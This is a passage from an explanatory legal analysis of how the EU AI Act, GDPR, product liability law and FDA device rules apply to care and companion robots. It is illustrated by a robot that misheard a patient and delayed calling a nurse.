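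The directive does not cover claims that the nurse or hospital was negligent. These claims still fall under national law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on fault-based claims involving AI.

Some duties under the AI Act already apply. According to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, a system that talks to people must disclose that it is an AI unless this is obvious, and anyone using emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, with some exceptions. The second duty would cover a robot that judges from a patient's voice whether she is upset.

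The stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. Bagave and colleagues summarise developers' duties as managing risks, using suitable data, keeping records, giving clear instructions, allowing people to intervene, and maintaining accuracy and cybersecurity. Hospitals that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

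These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published. A type of robot first sold before the new date can remain exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital that buys a robot in 2027 may therefore have to obtain logs and oversight through its contract.

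Further changes may follow the postponement, though none is law yet. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published last December, would amend the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warns that the duties on risk management, data, transparency, oversight and robustness would then no longer apply directly to medical devices. The association represents testing organisations, which have a commercial interest in keeping the duties, but its account of the legal effect is specific. On 3 December the European Parliament's health committee supported removing overlapping requirements, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants the Commission to write adapted rules for medical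 AI, and hospitals to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk devices.

Patients' right to an explanation may also be narrower than they expect. Ankolekar writes that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis to ask for explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. But Article 86, which creates this right, covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes emotion recognition and the triage of emergency patients, but not medical devices in general. A patient could use Article 86 if the hospital's decision about her was based on a robot that ranks emergency patients, but probably not if it was based on one that only monitors tablets.

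The GDPR is more immediately useful to the patient. Under Article 15, she can ask the hospital for a copy of her personal data without having to prove that anyone was at fault. The copy should include the recording of "I feel shaky" and the words the robot recognised, if the hospital still has them.

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and people subject to such decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar points out that most medical AI only advises a clinician, so the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a robot's priority score might count if nurses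 nearly always follow it.

The robot's decision to wait fits Article 22 better than most medical AI decisions do, because no human took part in it. The patient would still have to show that two hours without a nurse affected her significantly. Her broken hip makes that easier to argue, though the hospital could reply that the disease caused the break.

In 2025 the court also ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. Sending a complicated formula doesn't satisfy this duty. The court suggested that the company might show how different data would have changed the result. For the patient, this could be one sentence: "If the robot had heard 'shaky', it would have called a nurse at 17:21." The hospital would first have to check that this was true.

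### What the FDA asks of software

In the United States, a program that explains its recommendations can be exempt from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

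The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the program's purpose, inputs, logic, underlying data and test results. Earlier guidance treated software that gives only one recommendation as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

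A care robot that decides when to call a nurse would rarely qualify for the exclusion. If it infers a fall or illness from sensor readings, it probably analyses a kind of signal that disqualifies it. The exclusion also doesn't cover advice to patients or their families. The FDA considers that clinicians may not have time to review the basis for an urgent alert, and a nurse can't review the basis for a decision to wait if the robot never reports that decision.

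The test is only whether a clinician *can* review the reasons, and the experiments on explanations suggest that clinicians who do review them may still miss mistakes.

Under FDA rules, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval for a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets manufacturers instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

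For the robot that misheard "shaky", a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the speech recognition if the new version performs at least as well as the old one on recordings of patients with Parkinson's disease. The plan would not let the manufacturer replace a fixed timer with a language model planner unless it covered that change too. It would also help a patient who sued after an update, because it would state in advance which tests the new version had to pass.

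### Robots sold as companions or reminder aids

Many robots in patients' homes are not covered by these device rules. In the EU and the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. EU law covers products intended for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Robots sold for company, entertainment or general well-being are normally not medical devices, nor are robots that only remind patients to take a tablet. A companion robot such as ElliQ, which chats and can track medicines, would not be a medical device if its maker sold it only for company and reminders, but it probably would be if its maker advertised that it detects illness.

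American law is similar for companion robots and other low-risk wellness products, and the FDA generally does not regulate simple medication reminders. It does regulate "remote medication management systems", which store prescribed medicines, release them on a schedule set remotely by a professional, and record what happened. A dispenser like those in Finland could fit this description, but a robot that only tells the patient to open her own pill box would not.

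According to its trial registration, Alter-Ego, the Italian robot that listens for words such as "pain", falls outside medical device law because it does not diagnose or treat patients. That reason would no longer be enough if its maker sold it to monitor ALS symptoms.

More products may soon avoid independent assessment, even if they are medical devices. According to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, the Commission's proposal would move some software that informs care in non-serious situations into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices depend on an independent assessment, so they would not apply to this software either.

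Other laws still apply to a robot that falls outside medical device law. A robot with moving parts may come under EU machinery rules, and the amended AI Act requires the Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI to those rules by August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI also applies. The new Product Liability Directive covers companion robots, so the patient could still claim if the robot was defective. But she couldn't rely on a breach of medical device rules to have the defect presumed, and the maker could argue that nobody should expect a companion robot to recognise a medical problem.

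That argument would be weaker if the maker could foresee that people would rely on the robot for their health, and stronger if the instructions clearly warned against this and a hospital put the robot on a ward anyway. The hospital would then have chosen a use that neither the maker nor a regulator had assessed, and the patient's best claim might be against the hospital.
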